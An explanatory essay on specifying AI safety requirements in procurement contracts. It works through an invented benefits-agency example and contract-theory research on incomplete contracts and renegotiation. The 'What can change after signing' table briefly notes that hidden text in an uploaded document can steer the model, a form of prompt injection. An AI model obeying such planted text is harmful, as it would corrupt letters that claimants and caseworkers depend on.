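# Can safety requirements for an AI system be fully specified before the contract is signed?

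## What it means to fix safety requirements before signing

In procurement, an organisation describes what it needs, compares suppliers' offers, signs a contract with one supplier and then checks that what arrives matches the contract. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system, part of the description concerns safety: what the system must not do, how often it may fail and who steps in when it does. Buyers have good reason to write these requirements before they sign, while they can still choose another supplier. But the system, its users and the rules around it may all change during the contract, so it is doubtful that requirements written at the start can settle every later safety question.

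### An invented contract

In an invented example, a benefits agency signs a three-year contract with an integrator, a firm that builds a finished system on a model it may not control. The system reads a claimant's file and drafts a letter telling her whether she qualifies for a benefit and why. A caseworker reads the draft, corrects it and sends it. The agency has no contract with the developer, the company that trained the underlying language model.

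Over the three years, the developer retires old versions and releases new ones, and the integrator replaces the model six times. Seven models therefore draft letters under a contract that the parties negotiated with the first one in mind, and each is used for a little over five months on average. Errors in the letters matter because an eligible person who reads that she does not qualify may never appeal.

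### Requirements and acceptance tests

The international standard on requirements, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines a requirement as a statement that "translates or expresses a need and its associated constraints and conditions". It defines a condition as a measurable attribute that marks the circumstance in which the requirement applies. Someone therefore has to think of the circumstance before writing the requirement, and most of the trouble with AI contracts starts with having to do this.

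A safety requirement limits harm, as in "No draft shall tell a claimant that she fails a test which her file shows she meets." By contrast, "The assistant shall draft a letter within one minute" is a requirement for useful function. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* describes the aim of safety engineering as eliminating hazards where possible and minimising the risk where not, for software as well as hardware, from design to disposal. A requirement to eliminate a hazard is worded "no draft shall", while a requirement to minimise the risk puts a number on what may remain, such as "at most two drafts in a thousand".

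An acceptance test is the test a delivered system must pass before the buyer takes it and pays. In US federal purchasing rules, *46.101 Definitions* describes acceptance as the act by which an authorised official takes ownership of "existing identified supplies" or approves specific services as performance of the contract. The agency might run 1,000 old files through the assistant and accept it if no more than two drafts break the safety requirement. That result applies only to the system tested that day. Unless the contract obliges the integrator to run the test again, six of the seven models will have gone into service without passing it by the end of the term.

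The same federal rules also grade failures by severity. The gravest category, "critical nonconformance", covers failures likely to create hazardous or unsafe conditions for people who use or depend on the supplies or services, or to prevent a vital agency mission. A wrongly refused benefit may not qualify. The claimant depends on the service, but "hazardous or unsafe" more naturally describes faulty brakes than a mistaken refusal letter. An agency that wants this category to cover wrong refusals would do better to write that into the contract than to argue the point afterwards.

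### Three senses of "complete"

A complete contract specifies, for every situation that matters, what the system must do and how compliance is judged. An incomplete contract either omits some situations that later arise or covers them incorrectly. People who disagree about whether a contract can be complete often mean different things by "complete".

**Every situation has its own entry.** Scott and Triantis (2005), in *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of Contract Design*, call this ideal the complete, contingent contract, which specifies obligations in each possible state of the world. According to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), drafters of such a contract for a language model would have to define the right action, and the right score for the model's response, for every possible pair of input and output. The paper calls this practically infeasible, partly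 because the space of possible outputs is too large to handle. The agency's problem is smaller, but twenty yes-or-no facts about a claimant still give 1,048,576 combinations.

This argument proves less than it seems to, because a buyer needs to specify requirements only for the situations that matter, and thousands of those combinations call for the same letter. The harder problem is that, on the day of signing, nobody has a list of the situations that matter.

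**A general rule covers every situation.** Lawyers usually call a contract incomplete when it has a gap, meaning a situation for which it states no obligation. Scott and Triantis point out that closing such gaps takes almost no effort. A promise to deliver a blue widget on a fixed date for $10,000 is what they call "obligationally complete", because it applies whatever happens. The agency can do the same in one line: "Every letter shall be correct under the law in force on the day it goes out." That sentence applies to all seven models and to statutes not yet passed.

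The general rule does not guarantee a sensible result. Scott and Triantis explain that economists call a contract incomplete if it fails to provide the efficient obligations in some state of the world, for instance if it requires delivery of a widget that costs more to make than it is worth to the buyer. Suppose the agency's contract reads: "The integrator shall keep the model tested at acceptance in service for three years." That sentence covers every situation. If a caseworker discovers in the second year that the model misreads the files of people with two employers, the integrator is still obliged to keep using it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives a more everyday example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement looks complete, but neither party meant to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed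 the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

**A court or auditor can check every term.** Scott and Triantis distinguish between what the parties can observe and what a court can verify. For example, the agency and the integrator might both notice that drafts have grown more discouraging since the last replacement, but be unable to prove it to a judge. SWEBOK's *Software Requirements*, a chapter of a reference guide to software engineering, treats verifiability as an essential property of every software requirement, but notes that verification can be difficult or costly. Engineers may have to build a simulation, for instance, to check how many calls a call centre can handle.

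A contract can meet this standard without protecting anyone, for example by requiring only that "no letter shall exceed 400 words," which is easy to check. A rule broad enough to cover everything, such as "correct under the law," requires someone to judge each letter on its merits, while a threshold that a machine can check covers only what it measures. Complete specification in the full sense requires coverage, sensible obligations and proof at once, which is much harder to achieve than a contract without gaps.

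### What can change after signing

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the integrator places before each request. Tools are outside functions, such as a database search, that the model can call. All the examples in the table come from the invented contract.

| What changes | Example | Who brings it about |
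|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | A new version states refusals more firmly than the old one | Developer |
| The system prompt and tools | The assistant gains a tool that looks up earnings in tax records | Integrator |
| The data the system meets | A recession brings in many self-employed claimants, whom the test files barely included | Neither party |
| The users | Temporary staff replace experienced caseworkers and send drafts unread | Agency |
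| The purpose | Managers begin to use the drafts to pick out claims for fraud checks | Agency |
| The law, or knowledge of the risks | A legislature moves the income limit; researchers find that hidden text in an uploaded document can steer the model | Outsiders |

Only the first row concerns the model itself. Version pinning, a promise to keep serving one fixed version for a stated time, would not prevent the changes in the other five rows, two of which the agency causes itself. The ISO/IEC/IEEE term "context of use" covers users, tasks, equipment, and the physical and social surroundings. If any of these changes, a system can fail a requirement it met last month, even if nobody has altered the system.

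Several of these changes have recent parallels in US government purchasing. The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) reports that model providers regularly release new versions, modify configurations and discontinue older products. A disagreement over purpose led to a much more public break. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, recounts that all federal agencies were ordered to stop using the developer Anthropic's technology after a dispute with the Department of Defense, which reportedly wanted to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". On that account, the dispute was about what the buyer could do with the model, and an acceptance test would not have caught it.

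Rules can also change after a contract is signed. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, put a new clause on language models into effect on 19 October 2026, and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. According to The Legal 500, an executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so anyone searching US federal documents for the relevant rules now needs both terms.

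### Who signs and who controls the model

In the simplest supply chain the developer trains the model, the integrator builds the delivered system and the buyer uses it. Real chains often have more links. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* describes developers who reached federal agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms while they waited for their own security accreditation. It also describes a chatbot run by the GSA that gives staff a choice of models from several developers. (Labels vary as well. ISO/IEC/IEEE count as a "developer" anyone who analyses, designs or tests during development, which would include the integrator.)

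The buyer's contract binds the party that signs it. The first draft of GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defines the "Contractor" as the entity that contracts directly with the agency. A separate term, quoted in Mondaq's *AI For GSA Contractors* (2026), covers a "Service Provider" that provides, operates or licenses the AI system "but is not a party to the contract". In the invented case, the integrator is the contractor and the developer is the service provider. The integrator answers to the agency for a model whose weights it cannot inspect or alter. It hears about changes when the developer chooses to announce them, unless its supply agreement requires more.

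The obvious remedy is to pass the buyer's terms down the supply chain, a practice known as flow-down. It works where there is a contract at each link. The contractors' trade body PSC (2026) told the GSA that flow-down obligations were unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The objection has merit, because a developer that has published its weights may have no agreement with the integrator to which the terms could be added. However, an integrator that holds its own copy of the weights can keep that copy unchanged indefinitely, which gives the buyer a stable model even if the developer is not bound by the buyer's terms.

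How much the buyer can write into the contract depends on what it buys. For an off-the-shelf product, Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* advises the purchasing team to compare the vendor's standard licence terms with its own requirements and look for gaps. For a customised system, the team can put its requirements into the contract. A contract may allocate tasks, liability and remedies, but *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) points out that it cannot override the statutory role that the facts and the Act assign to a party.

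### Three positions

One approach is to specify every safety requirement before signing. US purchasing law encourages this because agencies must judge bids solely on criteria stated in the solicitation, as David Rubenstein notes in The Regulatory Review's *Retooling the Acquisition Gateway for Responsible AI*. If the benefits agency thinks of a safety requirement only after the bids arrive, it cannot use that requirement to choose the winner. Safety engineering also supports early specification. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C*, an earlier edition of the military standard, states that success depends on "definitive statements of safety objectives and requirements". The approach depends on whether the agency can foresee, before the first letter goes out, the problems that will arise with seven models and three years of claimants.

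Others would specify little before signing and adapt later. The Open Contracting Partnership holds that a good contract is "short and clear" and a tool for collaboration, that even the most stringent one is no failsafe, and that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield lend this approach some theoretical support by stressing that law and culture supply implied terms where human contracts are incomplete, though customs for buying AI may not be settled enough to do the same. The approach is weakest on residual control rights, the term lawyers and economists use for the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. If the agency's contract gives those rights to nobody, the integrator and the developer will in practice decide, because they run the system. Rubenstein traces most of the difficulties of contract performance to the government's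 dependence on the market, made worse by its lack of information, and a short contract reduces neither problem.

The remaining position is to specify in advance how the parties will handle changes, without trying to predict them. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) recommends that buyers define "rules of change" that cover who approves a model update, how users hear about altered behaviour, and which critical functions must stay stable. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes that cities buy AI as maintained infrastructure, with versions and periodic reviews. The sample clauses in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) include an update schedule with its costs, triggers for pausing the system or rolling it back, and new authorisation when the system's scope changes. These are recommendations, and whether contracts written this way are safer is an empirical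 question.

This approach still requires some foresight. The contract has to define a material change, meaning one large enough to trigger a duty such as notice or re-testing. A definition that mentions only new model versions and new tools will miss a new use, such as managers starting to use drafts for fraud checks. A catch-all clause can close the gap by requiring the agency's written consent for any change not on the list. This is the kind of general rule Scott and Triantis describe, applied to decisions instead of letters, and it too can produce a bad result. If the developer withdraws a model on eight weeks' notice and the agency needs twelve to test its successor, the agency must either refuse consent and have no assistant, or consent and send out letters from a model it has not finished testing.

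## Deciding how much to write down in advance

An agency that must choose between no assistant and an untested one will wish it had signed a clause on sudden withdrawals. But somebody would have had to think of the problem, lawyers would have had to draft the clause, and the integrator might have raised its price for accepting it. Every clause takes work and may raise the price, so at some point the agency has to stop drafting and sign. Economists have argued since the 1980s about where that point lies, mostly with roads, buildings and widgets in mind, and much of the argument is about why contracts have gaps at all.

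### Why contracts have gaps

*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) gives three usual reasons why contracts are incomplete. The parties may fail to foresee an event, or be unable to describe it. They may foresee it but find it too expensive to write into the contract. Or the event may depend on a fact that both parties can observe but a court cannot verify.

Another month of drafting would help with only some of these. A longer clause about tone would still not let the agency prove to a judge that the drafts have grown more discouraging. Gaps left because of drafting costs are easier to reduce. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) separates "ink costs", which come from writing a clause, from "search costs", which come from thinking through what a contract implies. Tirole's example is the price of oil. Anyone can foresee that it may rise, but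 two firms may sign a long contract without linking their price to it because nobody thought of it at the time. The withdrawal of a model version is similar. Developers withdraw versions regularly, and an hour with someone who has run such a system would probably bring this up.

*Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1985) describes a harder problem. Two parties might list everything that could change, such as exchange rates, strikes and a war in the Middle East, and still not know how those changes would affect the deal's value to each of them. They may learn that only after working together for some time. The agency faces this problem with every new model. It can write "if the developer releases a new version" on the first day, but it cannot yet know how that version will affect the letters of people with two employers.

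### Fixing the gaps later

Parties who find a gap in their contract after signing can bargain over new terms, which economists call renegotiation. Hart and Moore asked what a contract is good for if the parties can always renegotiate.

In their model, a buyer and a seller contract for one unit of a good. After signing but before delivery, both learn *v*, the good's value to the buyer, and *c*, the seller's cost of supplying it. They should trade whenever *v* is at least as large as *c*. But a court sees only whether they traded, how much the buyer paid, and any letters the parties choose to show it, not *v* or *c*. The contract can therefore fix only two prices, *p*₁ if they trade and *p*₀ if they do not. Neither side has to trade, so without a revision they will trade only if both gain from it, which means *v* ≥ *p*₁ − *p*₀ ≥ *c*.

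Suppose the contract sets a price of $100,000 for delivery and nothing for non-delivery. The seller's cost then rises to $110,000, while the good is worth $130,000 to the buyer. At the contract price the seller would refuse to deliver, and both would lose a worthwhile trade. Hart and Moore assume that the two can always agree to replace the contract. They show that, when either side can deny having received the other's letters, the parties revise the price to $110,000, just enough to make the seller deliver. If the good had instead cost $70,000 to supply and its value had fallen to $90,000, the price would have dropped to $90,000. Trade goes ahead whenever the good is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller, even if the original price was wrong.

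According to Hart and Moore, the parties sign a contract in advance rather than wait and bargain later because by then each will have made investments that tie it to the other. Before signing, the agency can choose among many integrators. A year later it has retrained its caseworkers and connected its case files, and an integrator that knows this can ask for a high price. If the agency expects to lose much of the benefit of retraining in that bargain, it will retrain less. A contract signed early limits how the later bargain can divide the gains.

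In Hart and Moore's model, the buyer and seller both learn the value and the cost before they trade, so they revise the contract in time. An important limitation for safety requirements is that the agency and the integrator may both be unaware that a new AI model misreads some files until the letters have gone out. They can still renegotiate the contract then, but that will not correct the letters already sent.

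### Must unforeseen events spoil a contract?

Maskin and Tirole (1999) argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that unforeseen events need not make an efficient contract impossible, because people who cannot describe what will happen may still be able to say what it might be worth to them. A contract can then be written in terms of those payoffs, and the parties can fill in the physical details once they know them. The agency cannot describe the model that will draft its letters in the third year, but it may have a fair idea of the range of benefits that a replacement could bring. If it can attach probabilities to that range, Maskin and Tirole's "irrelevance theorem" implies, under some further assumptions, that the contract can be as efficient as if the agency could describe the model.

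The difficulty is that, when the time comes, each party will be tempted to misstate its value or cost to get a better price. Maskin's later paper gives a procedure that removes this temptation.

The seller announces its cost and the buyer announces its value, and the price is the sum of the two announcements plus a constant. A buyer who understates the value therefore pays less. Suppose the true value is $100,000 and the buyer says $60,000. If the seller challenges the figure, the buyer pays a fine *f* and must choose between taking delivery for $80,000 and getting no delivery for no payment. A buyer who really valued the good at $60,000 would refuse delivery, but this buyer gains $20,000 by taking it, which reveals the lie. If the buyer had been truthful, the challenge would have failed and the seller would have had to pay 2*f*. The buyer can challenge the seller's figure in the same way.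 Knowing this, both tell the truth. The price formula also gives each of them the full benefit of its own investment, so both invest the efficient amount.

No agency will buy software this way, and Maskin himself says the procedure does not resemble contracts in use, although he thinks auctions and options work by similar logic. He and Tirole meant to test what economists' assumptions imply. They objected that the incomplete-contracts literature assumed people were rational enough to forecast every payoff yet unable to write a contract around what they could not describe. In a survey, Tirole (1999) called this a tension between rationality and transaction costs.

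For a buyer, the assumptions are the useful part of the theorem, because each marks a place where real contracts may fail.

Both parties must be able to forecast payoffs and learn afterwards what happened. Neither condition is safe to assume with a language model. The agency does not know how often a future version will wrongly refuse a claimant, and it may never find out about wrongful refusals that claimants did not appeal.

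The theorem that makes advance description look unnecessary also has a technical condition, welfare-neutrality. Roughly, if two situations are identical in everything that affects the parties' preferences, the contract must give the parties the same payoffs in both. Maskin and Tirole point out that this fails when a principal pays an agent for effort the principal cannot see. The payment then has to depend on some sign of effort, which matters only as evidence. Once the result is in, no procedure can get the parties to reveal that evidence, so they must describe the measure in advance. An integrator's care over safety is largely effort that the agency cannot see. If the agency wants to pay for that care, or penalise its absence, it should write down before signing which test results or incident counts will serve as evidence. This exception is one of the better theoretical arguments for early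 specification.

The dispute with Hart and Moore began over the last assumption. In Maskin's procedure, the seller must pay the fine for a failed challenge to an outsider, because a buyer who stood to receive it could deliberately make a justified challenge fail. But just before the seller pays, seller and buyer would both do better to cancel the fine and split the money. If they can renegotiate, the fine is no longer a credible threat and so no longer gives an incentive to tell the truth.

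Hart and Moore's reply, *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), offers a model meant to give the idea of incomplete contracts a rigorous foundation. As Maskin describes the argument, it rests on the parties' inability to promise not to renegotiate. When there are also very many possible situations, the parties do no better with procedures like his than with no contract at all.

Maskin and Tirole gave two answers. The first was that determined parties could bind themselves by registering the contract publicly and adding a clause that lets whoever reveals a secret second contract collect a large penalty. Each party would then have a reason to inform on the other. The second relies on risk aversion, the dislike of gambles with no average gain. A seller whose challenge fails tosses a coin with the buyer for a very large sum, instead of paying an outsider. The buyer gains nothing from the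 toss on average, so it has no reason to make a good challenge fail, but a risk-averse seller wants to avoid the toss and will not challenge without cause.

Neither side won outright. Hart and Moore's result holds only if the parties are risk-neutral and cannot commit themselves. The theorem requires people to see their future payoffs clearly, which Maskin concedes "may well be too much to expect". Maskin and Tirole both wanted a theory of bounded rationality, meaning limited foresight and calculation, and both said that economists did not yet have a good one. Klein (2013), in *Hart on Incomplete Contracts*, notes that Hart has since turned to a new explanation based on "reference points", roughly what each side feels the contract entitles it to.

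The dispute is little help with harm to outsiders, because "efficient" in all these models means efficient for the buyer and the seller. A claimant who loses her benefit is not a party to the contract, so her loss counts only as far as the agency chooses, or is legally required, to treat it as its own.

### When thinking harder is a waste

Tirole's 2008 paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2009, assumes that foresight costs money instead of assuming it is perfect. The parties to a contract know that something might go wrong but not what, and they can pay to look for it. Surprisingly, they may spend too much on this search and sign a contract that is too complete.

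A buyer and a seller start with a standard design, A. With probability ρ, A is the wrong design and is worth Δ less to the buyer than a better one, A′, which neither has thought of yet. The seller can convert A into A′ after delivery at an extra cost *a*, which is smaller than Δ. The buyer cannot switch to another seller at that stage, so the seller takes a share σ of the gain from the conversion. Tirole calls this amount, *h* = σ(Δ − *a*), the hold-up.

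Before signing, the buyer can spend money on lawyers, consultants or its own staff's attention. The more it spends, the higher *b*, the probability of discovering A′ if A is wrong. For the two parties together an early discovery saves only the conversion cost *a*. The hold-up just moves money from one to the other. For the buyer, though, the discovery saves the whole conversion cost and the hold-up as well, less the discount that it would have received at the outset from a seller who expected to collect the hold-up later. The buyer therefore searches too hard whenever

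(1 − ρ)Δ / (1 − ρ*b*) > *a*.

Suppose, for illustration, that ρ is 20%, Δ is $500,000 and *a* is $100,000, that the parties split gains evenly, and that the seller expects the buyer to find half of such flaws. Raising *b* by one more percentage point then saves the two parties $200 in total but is worth about $544 to the buyer. The buyer would therefore pay $400 for that extra point, even though this would leave the two parties together $200 worse off.

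All the searching in this model is waste if conversion costs nothing. But when conversion costs nearly as much as the flaw itself, the buyer searches too little and the contract is too incomplete, because the buyer pays for the search while the seller shares the saving through a higher price.

Safety requirements seem closer to the reversed case. Tirole's buyer takes delivery, finds out at once whether the design is right, and gets the full value back by paying for the conversion. An agency can correct its assistant, but it cannot easily restore two years of benefit to people it has never identified. Late adjustment is therefore expensive, and part of the loss falls on claimants who are not party to the bargain. The charge of over-completeness fits better where late correction is cheap, as with the layout of the letters or the format of monthly reports, which lawyers can spend weeks on.

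Two of Tirole's side results matter to a buyer that plans to sign first and work out the details later. Under the same condition that makes the buyer search too hard, a seller who has spotted the flaw does better to keep quiet, because the later hold-up is worth more to it than the discount it gave. So the agency should not count on the integrator to point out that the standard design is wrong for people with two employers. Once the contract is signed, the buyer also has less reason to keep looking for flaws, since finding one no longer saves it from the hold-up, and this makes the plan unattractive to carry out in Tirole's model.

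### Complexity and the way the buyer pays

How much to specify also depends on how the buyer pays. Bajari and Tadelis (2001) modeled this in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, drawing on the private construction industry, where most contracts take one of two simple forms. The buyer either pays an agreed sum for the job (a fixed-price contract) or reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee (a cost-plus contract).

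The buyer first decides how complete a design to pay for. A more complete design costs more but makes changes partway through the project less likely. The buyer also chooses the form of payment. Under a fixed price, the contractor keeps whatever it saves, so it keeps costs down, but every design change has to be renegotiated, which causes delay. Under cost-plus, the buyer covers the contractor's costs, so the contractor has little reason to economise or to resist changes.

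A fixed-price contract therefore suits a complete design, while a cost-plus contract suits a less detailed one. A more complex project costs more to describe fully, so the buyer settles for a less complete design, expects more changes, and moves towards cost-plus.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the work costs $150,000 less under a fixed price than under cost-plus, but that a change costs $500,000 in delay and bargaining under a fixed price and $100,000 under cost-plus. The fixed price is better as long as the chance of a change is below 37.5%. For a simple project with a thorough design and a 10% chance of a change, the fixed price is $110,000 cheaper on average. For a complex project with a 60% chance, cost-plus is $90,000 cheaper on average. *Incentive versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, working paper, 2000) extends this reasoning and concludes that buyers do better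 to make more complex products in-house.

The benefits agency can expect the model to change six times in three years. On this reasoning, it might reimburse the cost of re-testing each new model and pay a fixed price for the case-file connection, which it can describe well. Cost-plus payment would remove the integrator's reason to resist re-tests but give it a reason to bill for long ones, and would not in itself make the letters safer.

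Chakravarty and MacLeod (2006), in *Construction Contracts*, found a weak point in Bajari and Tadelis's model, which treats bargaining power in a renegotiation as fixed even though a contract can alter it. For example, the standard forms that the American Institute of Architects has published since 1914 combine a fixed price with a right for the owner to order changes. The contractor must make small changes for free and expensive ones at a documented cost, which the owner pays.

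In their example, an owner who would pay up to $8,000 for a pink house hires a painter for $5,000, then learns that the neighbourhood allows only grey and that pink would bring a $10,000 fine. If a court enforced the contract as written, the owner would end up $7,000 worse off, so the painter could charge heavily for agreeing to a different colour. Under the standard form, the owner orders grey, which is worth $7,000 to her, and pays $1,000 for the new paint. The painter makes the $1,000 profit he had expected, and neither of them had to foresee the colour rule or renegotiate.

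This is encouraging for a buyer who cannot foresee much, though Chakravarty and MacLeod admit that they cannot prove the forms are efficient. They rely on the forms' long evolution through industry feedback and lawsuits, and contracts for language models have no such history. Also, the painter could do what the owner asked, but an integrator told to stop a model from misreading certain files may be unable to, because the developer controls the weights. A right to order changes is most useful when the party receiving the order controls what must change, such as the system prompt, the tools or the choice of model.

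### Evidence from roads, buildings and engines

The best estimates of what gaps in a contract cost come from highway paving. A state publishes plans with estimated quantities, contractors bid, the lowest bidder wins, and then the plans change. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2006) used regressions to show that contractors take such changes into account when they bid. They then fitted a model of bidding to estimate costs that no document records. Adaptation costs, which they define broadly, averaged about ten percent of the winning bid. The distortions from contractors' private information and local market power were much smaller. The journal version (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis 2014) also reports that renegotiation imposes significant adaptation costs.

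The ten percent figure depends on the model as well as the data. *Identification and Estimation of Auctions with Incomplete Contracts* (An and Tang, 2015) uses data from the same source, California's transportation department, and extends Tirole's model to auctions. It treats the payment for each change as a bargain in which the contractor recovers its extra cost and receives a share of the net gain. If a change brings $300,000 of benefit and costs $100,000, a contractor with 60% of the bargaining power would collect $220,000, compared with $100,000 under the architects' standard form.

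An and Tang found that winning contractors had more bargaining power than the state on average, though the state's bargaining power was about 12% higher on major projects than on minor ones. They estimated contractors' average mark-up at around 9%, which is not obviously "much smaller" than ten percent. The two studies define and estimate different quantities, so they don't contradict each other, but the difference is a reason not to assume that the ten percent applies to other kinds of contract. Both studies find that contractors anticipate gaps in the specification and bid accordingly, so a buyer who saves on specification should expect a higher price to offset some of the saving.

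*Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) examined private building contracts in Northern California from 1995 to 2000 to see when owners used competitive bidding and when they negotiated directly with a contractor. Its analysis suggests that auctions may do badly when the project is complex, the design is incomplete and there are few bidders. Auctions may also stifle conversation between buyer and seller, so that the buyer never hears what the contractor knows about the design. Because the owners chose their own method, the pattern shows what experienced buyers preferred, but not how the same building would have turned out under the other method. These findings are in tension with public purchasing rules, which push an agency to write its requirements before it talks to a winner. An agency that has to hold a competition can still consult possible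 suppliers while it writes the requirements.

Military buying has had some attention too: Crocker and Reynolds analysed the procurement of Air Force engines in *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts* (1993).

None of the road or building results proves that buyers should specify more. Paving contracts lose ten percent to adaptation, but a more thorough survey of the ground might have cost at least that much. The studies also measure financial costs, in industries where an engineer can usually see a defect by inspecting the work.

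### A worked estimate

An invented calculation can put the pieces together. The formula and all its figures are made up for illustration, and no study supports them.

Let *t* be the share of the situations that matter for which the contract has a suitable term, with each situation weighted by how likely it is. Drafters cover the easy situations first, and later ones are harder to think of, so let the cost of reaching coverage *t* be *c* × −ln(1 − *t*), where *c* now stands for the scale of drafting costs. Each halving of the remaining gap, 1 − *t*, then costs the same amount. Let *K* be the loss the agency would expect if the contract covered nothing, so that the expected loss from the gap is *K*(1 − *t*). The sum of drafting cost and expected loss is lowest when the cost of closing a little more of the gap equals the loss it prevents. This happens when *c*/(1 − *t*) = *K*, so the best gap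 is *c*/*K*.

With *c* at $100,000 and *K* at $2 million, the best gap is 5%.

| Gap left in the contract | Drafting cost | Expected loss from the gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $161,000 | $400,000 | $561,000 |
| 10% | $230,000 | $200,000 | $430,000 |
| 5% | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| 1% | $461,000 | $20,000 | $481,000 |
| 0.1% | $691,000 | $2,000 | $693,000 |

The total changes little between 10% and 5%, so an agency doesn't need to find the exact stopping point. The stakes matter much more. If *K* were $20 million, the best gap would shrink to half a percent. It never reaches zero because, under the chosen formula, closing the gap completely would cost an infinite amount.

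If the model changes six times and each change makes a tenth of the surviving terms unfit, about 55% of the original terms still fit at the end. This figure treats the decline as continuous (*e* to the power −0.6); six separate cuts of a tenth leave 53%. A term written on the first day is worth only 55% as much, and the best initial gap rises from 5% to about 9%. Narrowing the gap from 9% to 5% would cost $60,000 in drafting but would prevent only about $45,000 of losses at the end of the contract.

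That comparison is harsh because it is based only on the contract's last day. Averaged over the seven models, about three-quarters of the terms fit, and the best initial gap is closer to 7%. Either way, the prospect of change is a reason to write only a little less at the start.

The calculation assumes that all terms become outdated at the same rate, but "no draft shall tell a claimant that she fails a test which her file shows she meets" could outlast every model, while a list of approved prompts might not last as long as a single model. It also treats an outdated term as if it were missing, although a term that requires a faulty model to stay in service is worse than no term. It doesn't let the agency add terms later, when they might be cheaper to write because the agency has seen the system at work. *K* includes claimants' losses only if the agency counts them.

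Most importantly, the calculation holds *K* fixed while everything else changes. A new model's failures may do more damage than the old one's. The agency may also have let its experienced caseworkers go, so that fewer people catch bad drafts and the integrator can charge more for each correction. If these changes raise *K* by about 82%, to $3.6 million, they cancel the effect of the wear and the best initial gap is 5% again. If they raise it further, the agency should write more at the start than it would for a system that never changed.

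## Checking whether the project resembles those where full specification worked

In the economic models, a contract is a bargain between two parties who care about cost. A public agency also has to show outsiders that it chose its supplier fairly and got what it paid for, so it has reasons to specify more than would minimize cost. Whether it can do so usefully depends on the project, which the agency can compare with a few large software projects that were almost fully specified and did very well.

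### The case for writing everything first

Suppose three integrators bid for the benefits agency's contract and each promises "safe and accurate" letters. The agency can compare their prices but not what it would get for each. If the tender instead allows at most two drafts in a thousand to wrongly state that a claimant fails a test, all three firms are pricing the same requirement.

*Rigidity of Public Contracts* (Moszoro, Spiller and Stolorz, 2016) describes a buyer that works this way, the East Bay Municipal Utility District in Oakland, California. For construction work, the utility writes prescriptive specifications, allows bidders no exceptions to them and compares bids on total cost. It opens the bids in public, and anyone can read them immediately afterwards. These rules would leave an official little room to favor a friend's firm.

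An official can also favour one firm by writing the specification around its product, a danger that Moszoro and his co-authors acknowledge. If a tender demands a particular cloud host and model size, the winner may already be decided. Fairness is therefore a stronger argument for detailed requirements about results than for detailed requirements about design.

The agency does best to settle expensive duties, such as re-testing every new model, while several integrators are still bidding, because it loses bargaining power once it depends on one.

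Finally, a written text lets outsiders hold both sides to it. An auditor, a losing bidder or a claimants' group can ask whether the agency enforced the limit of two in a thousand. This makes it harder for the agency to quietly waive the limit for a supplier it likes, and the integrator can refuse work that the text does not include. If two managers settle the limit by telephone, nobody else can check it. Claimants take no part in the negotiation, so for them this may be the best argument for a full text.

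### Why public contracts are rigid

Officials have a more self-interested reason for detail, and Moszoro and colleagues build their explanation on it. Political opponents, competitors and interest groups may challenge a public contract even when the official who signed it acted honestly. In the model, the official chooses the contract's rigidity, *R*, to minimise

*T*₀ρ(*R*)τ(*R*) + *K*(*R*).

Here *T*₀ is the official's loss if a challenge succeeds, ρ is the probability that somebody challenges the contract, τ is the probability that the challenge succeeds, and *K* is the cost of contracting. More rules make challenges rarer and less likely to succeed, but they cost more to write and apply.

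Suppose, using invented figures, that a successful challenge would cost $1 million. With a loose contract, the chance of a challenge is 10% and the chance that it succeeds is 50%, so the expected cost is $50,000. If $20,000 of extra clauses cut those chances to 5% and 20%, the expected cost drops to $10,000 and the clauses are worth writing. This calculation leaves out claimants' losses. It also ignores that the public pays for clauses that protect the official.

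To test the idea, the three economists collected 206,677 filings that companies had made to the US securities regulator between 1998 and 2013, and narrowed them to 7,190 commercial contracts and amendments. They used software to estimate each document's length by counting "the", "and" and "of", and to measure its rigidity by counting words such as "penalty", "litigation" and "certification".

Public contracts were about 19% longer on average and had roughly 30% more terms on arbitration, evaluation, litigation and penalties. Words that suggest flexibility, such as "reasonable" and "good faith", showed no reliable difference. Among the public contracts, those from states where the governor had won narrowly were about 26% longer, which fits the political explanation.

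However, "public" in this study means that the company filing the contract was a utility or belonged to a partly regulated industry such as telephones. The sample contains no contracts filed by government agencies, and only 230 of the 7,190 documents are main public contracts. The economists could not control for a contract's value or duration, so some contracts may be long simply because power stations are complicated. Even if the explanation is right, it covers only why officials write rigid contracts, not whether those contracts work better.

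Parties also renegotiate rigid contracts. In *Contractual Rigidity and Political Contestability*, Beuve, Moszoro and Spiller (2021) compared contracts in which the buyer was a public administration with similar private ones. The parties renegotiated the public contracts more often, which the researchers attribute to the public contracts' rigidity. Outsiders can at least read a formal amendment, but amendments take time, and a faulty model may keep drafting letters while lawyers work on one.

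The Oakland utility has refined its contract templates over decades and still budgets 5% to 10% for changes to a project. It also consistently struggles to estimate the cost of technology projects.

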